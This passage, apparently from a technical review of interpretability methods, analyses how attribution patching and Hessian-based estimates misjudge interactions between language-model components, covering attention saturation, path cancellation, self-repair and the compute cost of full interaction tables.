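The mixed derivative is $16\sigma''$, which is nearly zero at the clean corner, strongly negative in the middle of the square and strongly positive at the far corner, so no single point represents it well. The midpoint is outside the flat region but close to where the derivative is most negative, so the midpoint Hessian gives an estimate twice the true size. The shared path used by Integrated Hessians passes through both the negative and positive parts, but too little of its length is in the negative part.

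The patch-then-differentiate estimate recovers about two thirds of the interaction, because exactly patching one component moves the model partway out of the flat region. It gives the same wrong value, $-0.41$, in both orders.

Averaging the cross term over the centres of the square's four quarters gives $-0.71$, an error of about 10%. A coarse grid is therefore enough for this function, but it takes four Hessian evaluations, while the exact value takes one joint run in addition to the single-patch runs.

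### How far a small weight has to move

The same flatness affects words to which a head gives almost no attention in the clean run. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate how far such a word's score must rise before the head attends to it. If the clean weight is $\alpha$ and the other scores stay fixed, the threshold is about $\log(1/\alpha)$. A rise of $\log(1/\alpha) + t$ brings the weight to at least $\sigma(t)$, while a rise a few units below the threshold leaves it small.

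For a weight of 0.001, the threshold is 6.9. Raising the score by 6.9 increases the weight to 0.50, but raising it by half as much increases the weight only to 0.031. If two components each raise the score by half the threshold, each seems to do almost nothing alone, but their interaction is $+0.440$. The cross term at the clean run is only 0.012, so a researcher who ranked pairs by their cross terms would probably never check this one.

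Tanyel and Ayvaz derived the threshold to explain why a learned intervention can have a larger effect than copying a model's whole state at the same place. They trained single directions in the state of six small language models and compared each direction's effect with the largest effect possible under a first-order calculation. At least one training run exceeded this limit at 4,894 of 18,221 locations. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 85% of the learned effect at those locations, so most of the effect not captured by the gradients depended on changes in the attention weights.

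That is good evidence that interventions can push trained models out of flat attention regions, but training had selected these directions for their large effects. Copying the whole state, which is closer to ordinary patching, kept 90% of its total effect when attention was held fixed. The predicted rise in score minus the threshold was also no better than simple measures, such as the size of the change in the state, at ranking where the learned effect would run through attention.

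### Recomputing the softmax

AtP\*, the improved version of attribution patching from Kramár and colleagues, avoids the problem for queries and keys by not differentiating through the softmax at all. Ordinary attribution patching replaces everything after the patched query with a tangent. The query-key fix computes the first operation exactly and uses a tangent only for what follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store each head's queries and keys.
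2. Run the clean prompt, store the queries, keys and attention weights, and compute the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights.
3. To patch a query, combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the true new weights.
4. Multiply the change in the weights by the gradient from step 2.

Patching a key works the same way, except that one key affects the weights at every later position, so the estimate sums over those positions. The computation for a naive implementation grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues give a version whose computation grows with the square, as attention's does. Correcting every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

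In the sigmoid example, step 3 gives the exact change of $-0.878$ because the metric is the weight itself.

The main evidence comes from Pythia-12B, on a prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country, with Beijing and China as the contrast. Kramár and colleagues patched every query, key, value and head output at each position and compared the true ranking of their effects with the estimated one. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Patching many of these changed an attention weight by a large amount, as saturation would predict. The fix removed most of the serious misses and contributed more to AtP\*'s improvement on this prompt than the method's other change. The comparison covers only rankings on one pair of prompts, so it shows that saturation can hide important components but not how accurate the corrected effect sizes are.

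Zhang and Wang later found AtP\* less accurate than their second-order correction. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the median error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and their correction reduced it to 1.0%. However, this comparison doesn't test the query-key fix, because they patched head outputs, which come after the head's own softmax, so there was no query or key to correct. They also wrote their own implementation of AtP\*, which they describe as linearising the softmax in the backward pass, whereas the original recomputes the softmax exactly.

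The fix handles only the softmax that the patched query or key enters directly. A patch to an earlier head's output can saturate attention in many later heads or bring it out of saturation, but the method still treats attention in all of those heads as linear.

### Extending the fix to a pair

Kramár and colleagues apply the fix to one component at a time. The extension to pairs is derived below, but nobody appears to have tested it.

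Take a query $i$ and a key $j$ in the same head. Let $A(0)$ be the clean attention weights at the query's position, and let $A(i)$, $A(j)$ and $A(\text{both})$ be the weights after recomputing the softmax with the query, the key or both corrupted. If $g_A$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights, then

$$I_{ij} \approx g_A \cdot \big[A(\text{both}) - A(i) - A(j) + A(0)\big].$$

This is the usual double difference, applied to the softmax alone, with a linear approximation of the rest of the model. It includes both the product of the query and key changes and the curvature of the softmax, and it is exact when the metric is linear in the weights. In the example with two patches on the same score, it gives the correct $-0.645$.

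It also takes little computation. Changing one key rescales all the other attention weights at a query position by the same factor, so we can find each key's effect without recomputing the whole row. We do this once with clean queries and once with corrupted queries, then subtract, which covers every query-key pair in the head.

Two components in different heads of the same layer don't share a softmax, so the bracket is zero for them. They can still interact in later layers. To second order, that interaction is

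$$I_{ij} \approx \Delta A_i \cdot H_A \cdot \Delta A_j,$$

where $\Delta A_i$ and $\Delta A_j$ are the exact changes in the two heads' weights and $H_A$ is the Hessian of the metric with respect to the weights. This looks like an ordinary cross term, but it uses the true weight changes where an ordinary cross term uses their first-order approximations. If a saturated weight really falls by 0.878, the ordinary version enters a fall of 0.020 and makes the interaction 44 times too small.

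Neither formula corrects for saturation in later layers. To correct for it with pairs of head outputs, we would first have to trace both patches into the queries and keys of every later head, and a pair may act through many of those heads.

### Attention shared between similar words

A head can be flat even when no single weight is close to 1. In the earlier softmax example, two words with high scores carry the same information and a third word doesn't, so lowering both high scores has a much larger effect than lowering either one alone. The interaction is $-0.323$. The cross term at the clean run is $-0.042$, which has the correct sign but is only about an eighth as large.

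Unlike with the saturated weight, the gradient here is roughly right that each patch on its own has a small effect, but it misses the interaction between the patches.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, explain both cases with one formula. Let $a_j$ be the score of word $j$, $s_j$ its attention weight and $g_j$ the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. Then

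$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

A term disappears if either weight is near zero, as happens when one word gets all the attention. It also disappears if the two words contribute equally, because the gain from raising one weight then exactly cancels the loss from lowering the other.

Their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass. This halves the scores, which spreads the weights more evenly, so the third word gets more. With these flatter weights in the formula, the estimated effect of lowering either high score to 0 changes from $-0.008$ to $-0.095$. The two estimates now add up to $-0.19$, much closer to the joint effect of $-0.33$, but each is almost 30 times the true effect of lowering that score alone.

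Edin and colleagues tested this by lowering the two largest scores in attention rows where important words had nearly equal gradients. They found such rows in every input, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and data set. In Llama-3.2-1B, on a fact-checking task, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and GIM's gradients matched the joint effect better than ordinary gradients did. But they selected the rows by the same condition that makes the gradient vanish, so the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour depends on it. GIM also changes how gradients pass through normalisation and products. When they removed the three changes one at a time, removing the softmax change usually harmed the results least and sometimes improved them.

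Like attribution patching, GIM estimates every $I_{ij}$ as zero, but it moves part of the interaction into the separate scores. This suits circuit discovery, which removes many components at once. It probably also explains why Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than attribution patching for single heads on 12 of 13 tasks. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right quantity to estimate depends on the question. If a patch changes only one of the interacting scores, that score's separate effect is the correct answer.

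### Choosing a path around the flat region

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, try to avoid flat regions by changing the path along which they average the gradient. They start from a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient at five points on the straight line between the clean and corrupted activations. For one connection in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, they found the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line.

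Their method builds its path step by step, each time moving the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards the output with the corrupted activation. It then averages the gradient over the points along the path and multiplies this average by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

With 2.5% of GPT-2 small's connections kept, the circuit found using the new path preserved 80.1% of the model's performance on the Mary-and-John task, compared with 62.4% for the straight path and 56.9% for a single gradient. On the later-year task, where a single gradient already reached 96.3%, the new path reached 99.8%. The new path took almost five times as long as the straight path.

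The explanation for this gain is less convincing. A straight-line average can still be accurate when the path crosses a flat stretch, because the metric doesn't change there. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slope at the midpoints of five equal segments gives $-0.887$, within about 1% of the true value, even though the slope at the first point is nearly zero. The new method samples gradients on a curved path but multiplies them by the straight-line difference, so its scores need not add up to any change in the metric. Each step also has a fixed length, and the path need not end at the corrupted activation. The results therefore support using the method to rank connections, but not to estimate patching effects.

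It has no obvious version for pairs, because a path chosen to pass through steep regions would either leave the square that defines the exact interaction or give the steepest parts of that square too much weight.

### Hard switches

A softmax always gives the inputs it suppresses some weight, however small. Some other operations shut an input off completely, and then derivatives of every order at the clean run can be exactly zero.

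Suppose a ReLU unit has an input of $-1$, and two patches each raise that input by 0.8. Neither patch alone turns the unit on, but together they bring its output to 0.6, so the interaction is $+0.6$. The gradient and Hessian are zero in the clean run and after either patch, so the Hessian estimate is zero, and so is the patch-then-differentiate estimate in either order. If the first patch raises the input by 1.2 instead, it turns the unit on by itself. Patching that component first then gives the correct interaction of 0.8, while patching the other first still gives zero. Replacing the ReLU with a softplus would make the zero estimates nonzero, but it would also change the unit being studied.

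Top-$k$ features are harder because their outputs jump. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and a top-$k$ version keeps the $k$ features with the highest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $k=1$, two features have values of 5 and 4, and the metric is the output of the first. Two patches each lower the first feature's value by 0.6. Either patch alone lowers it to 4.4, which is still the highest value, but both together lower it to 3.8, so the second feature is kept and the first is set to zero. The joint effect is therefore $-5$ and the interaction is $-3.8$, but the first-order estimate of the joint effect is $-1.2$ and the Hessian is zero.

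Averaging along the path doesn't help either. The average slope gives $-1.0$ because it leaves out the drop from 4 to 0 at the switch, so Integrated Gradients loses completeness here. Replacing a ReLU with softplus wouldn't restore it, because the jump comes from the choice of features. We would have to smooth that choice instead.

Zhang and Wang describe the ReLU or top-$k$ step in a sparse autoencoder as an additional source of curvature and leave measuring it to future work. But the step has zero curvature at almost every point, so a Hessian-vector product would miss its effect. Patching a feature's output directly bypasses that feature's own ReLU or top-$k$ step, and Kramár and colleagues point out that most features are inactive on any given run, which makes exact patches of the active ones more practical. However, if a patch changes the input to a later autoencoder, it can still change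 which features that autoencoder selects.

Mixture-of-experts models have the same problem on a larger scale. They replace an MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. The gradient passes only through the chosen experts and their weights. A patch that changes the routing replaces one expert's whole output with another's, but the gradient contains no information about what an unchosen expert would have produced.

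The principle behind the query-key fix suggests recomputing the router's choice of experts instead of differentiating it, though this too is a derivation that nobody seems to have tested. Suppose the lowest-scoring chosen expert scores 0.5 above the highest-scoring unchosen one, and each of two patches reduces this gap by 0.3. Neither patch changes the routing alone, but together they do. The single-patch runs already contain each patch's change to the router's scores, so adding these changes for every pair takes almost no computation. Any pair whose combined change reverses the order should get an exact joint run. Pairs that come close to a reversal need one too, because normalisation couples the two patches before they reach the router, which makes the sum only approximate. In later layers, the router's input can also depend on how the two patches interact in earlier layers, so the check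 can miss a switch entirely.

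## Effects that cancel along different paths

Attribution patching can miss an important component even when nothing in the network is saturated. A component affects the output along many paths, some of which can help the prediction while others harm it. When these effects nearly cancel, the total effect is much smaller than the effects along individual paths, so a moderate error on one path can make the estimate very inaccurate.

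### One component, two paths

A head that writes "Mary" into the residual stream directly raises the logit for "Mary", but later layers read the same stream and may lower that logit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites earlier work on a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever word the model is currently predicting. Any earlier head that helps to predict "Mary" therefore also strengthens the suppression of "Mary".

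An effect here is the amount by which patching lowers the metric, so a positive effect means the component helps. Suppose a component's direct effect is +1.00 and its effect through later layers is −0.80, for a total of +0.20. The gradient estimates the direct effect well because only the final normalisation and a linear map follow. The indirect path also crosses attention and MLP layers, so the gradient might estimate that effect as −0.98, an error of 22.5%. The estimated total would then be +0.02, which is 90% below the true total.

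If both paths had helped, the same error would have changed the total by only 10%, from 1.80 to 1.98. In general, if the direct effect is $D$ and the indirect effect is $-I$, a relative error of $\varepsilon$ on the indirect path becomes a relative error of $\varepsilon I/|D-I|$ in the total. In the example, cancellation multiplies the relative error by four.

An equal error in the other direction would give an estimate of +0.38, which is less harmful because an exact check of the top-ranked components would catch it.

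### Dropping one layer at a time

Kramár and colleagues address this problem with GradDrop, the part of AtP\* that removes gradients layer by layer:

1. Run the clean prompt once and keep the activations.
2. Choose a layer, set the gradient through its output to zero, and run a backward pass. Each component's estimate now includes only the paths that avoid this layer.
3. Repeat for every layer.
4. Average the absolute values of each component's estimates.

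Writing $\hat I_i^{(\ell)}$ for component $i$'s estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped, the score in a model with $L$ layers is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_i^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. Zeroing a layer's gradient is equivalent to taking the gradient with that layer clamped at its clean output.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.02. The score is $(1.00 + 10 \times 0.02)/11 = 0.11$, more than five times the ordinary estimate. This is about half the true effect, so the score is better suited to ranking components than to measuring their effects. The boost is smaller in models with more layers, and with the 36 layers of Pythia-12B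 the score would be 0.048.

GradDrop needs $L$ backward passes in addition to the computation for attribution patching, or $(L+1)/2$ if the code reuses intermediate results. For Pythia-12B that means 36 passes, or the equivalent of 18.5.

To check that cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. In the example this ratio is 5. Among neurons in Pythia-12B, on the prompt about Barcelona, the three worst misses that GradDrop repaired had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. At a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect must be at least 11.2 times the size of the total effect, so a 9% error in the indirect effect can be enough to bring the estimated total to zero.

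The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect paths, which this ratio doesn't measure. The direct evidence for the explanation is therefore two neurons on one pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues also found that GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because a component whose paths cancel on one prompt often has a clear effect on another. They recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts.

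Averaging absolute values loses the sign, so the score doesn't show whether a head helps or harms, and it can't reliably measure interactions. If patching one component changes another's effect from −0.2 to +0.2, the absolute value stays the same, so the difference between the scores is zero. Keeping the $L$ signed estimates avoids this and requires no extra computation. The ordinary estimate minus the estimate with a layer dropped is the signed first-order effect through that layer, which in the example is $0.02 - 1.00 = -0.98$.

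Zhang and Wang's comparison with AtP\* provides little evidence about GradDrop, because they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes under the patch. That rule is different from dropping each layer in turn.

### When second-order terms help

Second-order terms can correct the estimate in this example. If the indirect effect is quadratic in the strength of the patch, half the self-curvature supplies the missing +0.18, and the corrected total is exactly +0.20. The reliability score, which divides this correction by the first-order estimate, is $0.18/0.02 = 9$, well above the usual threshold of 0.3. Without the direct path, the same curvature would score only $0.18/0.98 = 0.18$, which is below the threshold, so the cancellation that makes the estimate worse also makes the problem easier to detect.

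When the first-order estimate is exactly zero, Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite, so their procedure always flags the component. But a component with almost no effect can also score highly. An estimate of 0.001 with a correction of 0.002 scores 2, although the corrected effect is only 0.003. Researchers should therefore look at the size of the correction as well as the ratio. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the score identified unreliable estimates with an accuracy above 0.97 (0.5 is chance) among the three quarters of components with the largest true effects. They don't report the accuracy for the bottom quarter, which would include components whose effects almost completely cancel.

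Curvature can also cancel between paths, which removes the warning it would otherwise give. Let $s$ be the strength of the patch, and suppose that one path contributes $1 - e^{-2s}$ to the effect and another contributes $-0.25(1 - e^{-4s})$. Both contributions level off as $s$ increases, but at different rates.

| | First path | Second path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
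| Half the self-curvature | −2.00 | +2.00 | 0 |
| True effect of the full patch | 0.86 | −0.25 | 0.62 |

The reliability score is exactly zero, yet the estimate is about 60% too high. The error comes entirely from third-order and higher terms, which don't cancel.

A gradient halfway along the patch gives 0.60, close to the true 0.62. Another possible check combines the reliability score with GradDrop. Dropping the second path's layer leaves only the first path, whose correction is as large as its estimate. The score is then 1, which flags the component. This check would need a Hessian-vector product for each combination of component and dropped layer, and nobody appears to have tried it.

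### Cancellation among pairs

Zhang and Wang measured how far self-curvatures cancel across components. They added the corrections of all the components below the 0.3 threshold, then divided the size of this sum by the sum of the corrections' individual sizes. The result was 0.64 for Pythia-410M, 0.43 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.20 for Gemma-2-2B, so in Gemma about four fifths of the total size cancelled. Omitting the corrections therefore causes less error in the sum of the separate effects than their sizes suggest, but the cancellation does not reduce the error for any single component.

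The same is true of cross terms. Suppose component 1 has a cross term of +0.6 with component 2 and −0.6 with component 3, and the metric has no other curvature. Patching component 2 then raises component 1's effect by 0.6, and patching component 3 lowers it by 0.6. But patching all three changes the metric by exactly the sum of their separate effects, and a Hessian-vector product along all three patch directions returns 0 for component 1, so neither result shows that component 1 interacts with the others.

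Similarly, in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions of L8H6 with L5H5 and with L10H7 that have opposite signs. Their sum is −0.127, much smaller in magnitude than either interaction.

Squaring the cross terms before adding them prevents this cancellation, and the variance of the random-sign products already equals this sum of squares. In the example with three components, component 1's entry is 0 in half the draws and ±1.2 in the other half, so its mean is zero but its variance is 0.72. A component with a large variance interacts with at least one other component, but finding which ones takes further work.

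Averages over prompts need a similar check. Kramár and colleagues found that single-component effects often change sign between prompts, and they measured this with a cancellation ratio. For the interaction of a pair, the equivalent is

$$1 - \frac{\big|\sum_p I_{ij}(p)\big|}{\sum_p \big|I_{ij}(p)\big|},$$

where $p$ runs over the prompts. The ratio is 0 if the interaction always has the same sign and 1 if the positive and negative values cancel completely. Four prompts with interactions of +0.5, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.4 have an average of only 0.025 but a ratio of 0.94. Rounding noise also produces ratios near 1, so a high ratio matters only if the individual interactions are clearly larger than the noise.

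### Self-repair

Cancellation between paths is also one explanation for self-repair, in which later components partly compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. Removing the three main name-copying heads of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, and Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads' direct contribution then rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the three heads therefore lowers the logit difference by about 0.85 when the backups can't respond, and the backups' response cancels two thirds of that effect.

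If the opposing path is already active in the clean run, the gradient includes its effect, which can cancel the main path's effect. GradDrop addresses this kind of cancellation. If the opposing path is a backup that is dormant in the clean run, the gradient leaves out its response, so attribution patching overestimates the main heads' effect and misses the backup.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition is already active. They had four language models judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers shifted these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on the other, and measured how the contributions of 81 later neurons and weight directions changed. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the shift. Of these,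 52 opposed the main neurons' signal ("counterweights") and 16 reinforced it.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three steps, and the lines predicted two intermediate steps with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a backup that switches on abruptly, although other smooth curves could also fit. A purely linear network would also produce a straight line, with a slope equal to the part of the main neurons' effect that passes through the later component. These counterweights can therefore arise without curvature, and gradients at the clean run should detect them. The 52 to 16 split may not be typical, because the researchers chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

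The evidence from GPT-2 small is mixed. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads on the Mary-and-John task, and the seven that followed a straight line were all counterweights. But AtP\* with GradDrop was only the best of the intact-model gradient scores that did poorly at finding the backups in Gong and colleagues' test. Dropping layers can restore the score of a head whose effect later layers cancel, but it can't raise the score of a backup that already has little effect.

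Neither group found that normalisation was the main cause. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the response they checked. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backups' effects still grew about 80% as much.

Both processes seem to occur in Pythia-410M. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the prompt. As they were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, and the heads that suppress the predicted word gradually stopped suppressing it. In a second test, the researchers kept the retrieval heads in place and removed only their direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads then barely responded, so their response to full removal must depend on other routes, which a gradient for the direct connection would miss.

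The sign of an interaction can't distinguish a counterweight from a dormant backup, because both give a negative $I_{ij}$ when the later head is recomputed. Their separate effects can, because in the intact model a counterweight harms the prediction and a dormant backup has no effect. L11H2 looks like a counterweight because it harms the prediction until the main name-copying heads are corrupted. L10H2 looks more like a dormant backup because it has little effect until then.

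## What a full table of interactions costs

A component whose effects cancel, or a backup that is dormant in the clean run, can have almost no effect of its own and still interact strongly with others. Choosing pairs by their components' separate effects would miss these interactions, so it is safest to estimate the interaction for every pair. The methods differ enormously in how much computation this takes.

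### Counting passes

For $n$ components and one prompt, exact patching needs one run per pair with both components patched, one run per component with only that component patched, and one clean run. Patch-then-differentiate needs, for each component, one gradient with that component patched, plus the clean gradient. The clean-point Hessian method needs one Hessian-vector product per component, because the product along $\delta_i$ contains the cross terms between $i$ and every other component $j$.

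Averaging the Hessian over several points multiplies the computation. If all pairs share one path, each point on it requires $n$ Hessian-vector products. If each pair has its own sample points inside its own square, pairs can't reuse each other's products, so every point requires a new one.

The table's last two columns convert these counts into forward-pass units. A gradient takes 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. A second backward pass takes about twice as much work as the computation it differentiates, or about 6 units.

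| Method | Passes, n = 144 | Passes, n = 1,024 | Work, n = 144 | Work, n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching (forward passes) | 10,441 | 524,801 | 10,400 | 525,000 |
| Patch, then differentiate (gradients) | 145 | 1,025 | 440 | 3,100 |
| Hessian at the clean run (products) | 144 | 1,024 | 870 | 6,100 |
| Hessian at 10 points on a shared path (products) | 1,440 | 10,240 | 8,700 | 61,000 |
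| Hessian at 4 points in each pair's square (products) | 41,184 | 2,095,104 | 370,000 | 19 million |

Zhang and Wang give the number of Hessian-vector products as order $n^2$, which would make the clean-point Hessian take more computation than exact patching. With $n$ products, it takes about 1/12 as much computation as exact patching for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and about 1/85 as much for 1,024 heads.

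Sampling each pair's own square takes about 36 times as much work as the joint runs that give the exact answer, so there is no reason to do it. The shared path with ten points takes less work than exact patching only above about 120 components. This fits Janizek and colleagues' finding that Integrated Hessians was slow with few features and fast with many.

Patch-then-differentiate takes one more pass than the clean-point Hessian but about half the computation, and it is exact in one of the two components. Both methods estimate each pair's interaction twice. The Hessian's two estimates are equal apart from rounding, so the second serves only as a check on the code. If the two patched-gradient estimates disagree, that is a useful warning.

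These counts assume additive shifts. Measuring clamped interactions exactly takes a second run for each pair of components in different layers, which adds 9,504 runs for GPT-2 small. The Hessian version needs far fewer extra passes, with one forward-mode derivative per upstream component. The unwanted part of its cross term is $(J\delta_i)\cdot H_{jj}\delta_j$, where $J\delta_i$ is the first-order change in $j$'s output when $i$ is patched. The forward-mode derivative for $i$ gives $J\delta_i$ for every downstream component, and the Hessian-vector product for $j$ already contains $H_{jj}\delta_j$.

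### Measured times

Zhang and Wang timed attribution patching with and without their one-step correction on one GPU.

| Model | Attribution patching | With the correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.4 s | 1.1 s | 2.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.8 s | 2.2 s | 2.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.1 s | 8.9 s | 2.9 |

If each correction used one shared product, as the ratios suggest, a product on Pythia-2.8B takes about 5.8 seconds. A full set of cross terms needs one product for each of the model's 1,024 heads, so it would take about 99 minutes per prompt. Computing 1,024 patched gradients instead would take at most 53 minutes.

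The timings for connections are harder to interpret. On GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, the one-step correction took 3.6 times as long as first-order scores, but the five-step correction took only 2.8 times as long. On Qwen2.5-0.5B's 179,749 connections, the one-step correction added almost no time. Five steps can't require less computation than one, so start-up time or differences in the code must account for part of these results.

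Zhang and colleagues provide the best direct comparison with exact patches. On Qwen3-8B, 1,600 exact patches took 13.98 seconds and 400 products took 51.77 seconds. At those speeds, patching all 662,976 pairs of the model's 1,152 heads would take about 1.6 hours per prompt, while 1,152 products would take 2.5 minutes. For 1,000 prompts, patching would take 67 days and the products would take 41 hours.

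At these speeds, though, exact patching is faster for up to about 28 components. The Mary-and-John circuit has 26 heads, so measuring all the single and joint effects takes 351 patches. The 26 products would take as long as 385 patches and give only estimates, so there is little reason to estimate pairwise interactions in a circuit of this size.

This break-even point depends on the code, because products can run in batches too. A researcher can put as many copies of the clean prompt in one batch as memory allows and differentiate each along a different patch direction.

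Computing exact tables for neurons is impractical. A layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons and about 103 million pairs. At the speeds measured for single neurons, jointly patching every pair would take 4 to 10 days per layer and prompt, depending on the task, while computing one product per neuron would take about 17 minutes.

### Memory and fast attention

Computing second derivatives also restricts which attention code a model can use. Ordinary attention code stores a weight for every pair of words. FlashAttention, a widely used faster version, computes these weights in small blocks and recomputes them in the backward pass, so it never stores the full set. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (*FlashBoB*, 2026) point out that FlashAttention supports the forward pass and the first backward pass, but not differentiating through that backward pass, which a Hessian-vector product needs.

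In a PyTorch forum thread, *RuntimeError*, a user who tried to compute the Hessian of a GPT model got an error that the derivative of the flash-attention backward pass "is not implemented". Another user solved the problem by writing out the matrix products and softmax as separate operations. The official overview of PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention* lists a setting, `sdpa_kernel`, that selects the attention implementation, but not which implementations support second derivatives, so anyone computing cross terms should test this on their own version. Zhang and colleagues computed attention as separate operations, in 32-bit precision, for both derivatives and exact patches.

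Storing the full matrix of attention weights takes memory that grows with the square of the prompt's length. Givans and colleagues tested a single attention layer of GPT-2 small's dimensions on four sequences of 8,192 tokens, and PyTorch's automatic differentiation ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU. One full set of attention weights for these sequences has 3.2 billion entries, or about 13 GB at 32 bits, and the second backward pass needs several arrays of this size. Their method extends FlashAttention's block-by-block approach to the second backward pass and handled 262,144 tokens on the same GPU. On ten complete models, it ran second-order training steps 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the fastest exact alternative did.

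Most patching experiments use prompts of a few dozen tokens, for which these arrays are tiny. The memory limit matters for long documents. Exact patching and patched gradients have a further advantage there because both work with ordinary FlashAttention.

Finite differences avoid the second backward pass. This method computes the gradient with component $i$ shifted by 1% of its patch direction, subtracts the clean gradient and multiplies by 100 to approximate the product along $\delta_i$. Zhang and Wang found that a finite-difference correction failed on Pythia-410M's Mary-and-John task, as their other single-step corrections did, but not on tasks with smaller patches. Shifting by 100% instead of 1% gives patch-then-differentiate, which is less affected by rounding because it doesn't magnify a tiny difference.

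### What a product can do that a patch can't

Patching a whole group of components at once gives their exact joint effect. A Hessian-vector product along the group's patch directions takes about nine times as much computation and gives only the second-order part of that effect, so group totals are a weaker argument for the Hessian than they first appear. The product does, however, divide the second-order part among the group's members, which the joint patch cannot do.

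The stronger argument for Hessian-vector products is that they are linear in the patch direction. The product along a sum of many patch directions equals the sum of the separate products, so one product can combine information about every component while still measuring the curvature at the same point. A gradient taken after patching hundreds of components at once would also include interactions of every higher order.

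Random probes, the products with random signs $z_k = \pm1$ that can isolate self-curvature, take advantage of this. They can estimate cross terms too. Multiplying entry $i$ by another component's sign $z_j$, instead of its own, gives

$$H_{ij} + \sum_{k \ne j} z_j z_k H_{ik},$$

where $H_{ij}$ stands for the cross term. The sum averages to zero over repeated draws, so the same few probes estimate every pair. After $R$ probes, the standard error is at most the size of row $i$ (the square root of its summed squares) divided by $\sqrt R$.

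After 64 probes, a cross term half the size of its row would be four standard errors above zero. In a row of 1,000 equal cross terms, none would be distinguishable from noise. Probes therefore suit components that interact strongly with a few others and weakly with many. For the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small's MLPs, computing one product per neuron would take about seven hours at the speed above, while 64 probes would take 45 seconds. Nobody appears to have tried using probes to estimate interactions between pairs of components.

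Zhang and colleagues tested the formula for the noise in self-curvature estimates from such probes. Over 41 combinations of head count and number of probes, the median ratio of observed to predicted error was 1.003, so the formula is reliable. By this formula, reducing the noise to the size of the self-curvature itself would take about 6,000 probes in Qwen3-8B on the Mary-and-John task, where the median ratio of cross terms to self-curvature was 77. Computing every self-curvature and cross term without noise takes only 1,152 ordinary products.

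With eight probes per prompt, the noise was about 27 times as large as the median head's self-curvature, so the probes mostly measured the strength of each head's interactions. On this task, using the probes to choose which heads to patch still reduced error by 17% with 16 patches per prompt and by 19% with 128, compared with patching the top-ranked heads using the same projected compute over 10,000 prompts. This suggests that heads with strong interactions also tend to have large attribution errors.

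### Screening pairs

When exact patching of every pair is too expensive, a researcher can rank the pairs with a cheap estimate and then measure the top ones exactly. *H-Sets* applies a similar two-stage approach to pixels in image classifiers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so the method computes only selected rows of the Hessian:

1. Divide the image into segments and choose a starting pixel in a segment, the one with the highest Integrated Gradients score.
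2. Compute that pixel's row of the Hessian and keep the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold.
3. Add them to the set, and repeat from the most strongly interacting pixel until the set reaches its limit, 2,000 pixels for ordinary photographs.
4. Build five such sets, then score each one by averaging first-order slopes along a path from a baseline image.

The smooth function that the method substitutes for ReLU is not softplus, which gave noisy interaction patterns.

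The whole procedure took 16 to 46 seconds per photograph, depending on the classifier, while Integrated Gradients took at most 0.25 seconds. *H-Sets* attributes the difference to second-order computation and the scoring rules, but the times for different numbers of sets suggest another cause. With one classifier on bird photographs, one set took 15.8 seconds and nine took 35.6, or about 2.5 seconds for each extra set. About 13 seconds therefore don't depend on the number of sets, which is more than half of the 25 seconds that five sets took. Segmenting the image probably accounts for much of this fixed time.

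Removing the pixels identified by the resulting maps usually reduced the classifier's accuracy more than removing those chosen by competing methods. This supports the procedure as a whole but is weak evidence that the Hessian ranks pairs correctly. Changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly affected the results.

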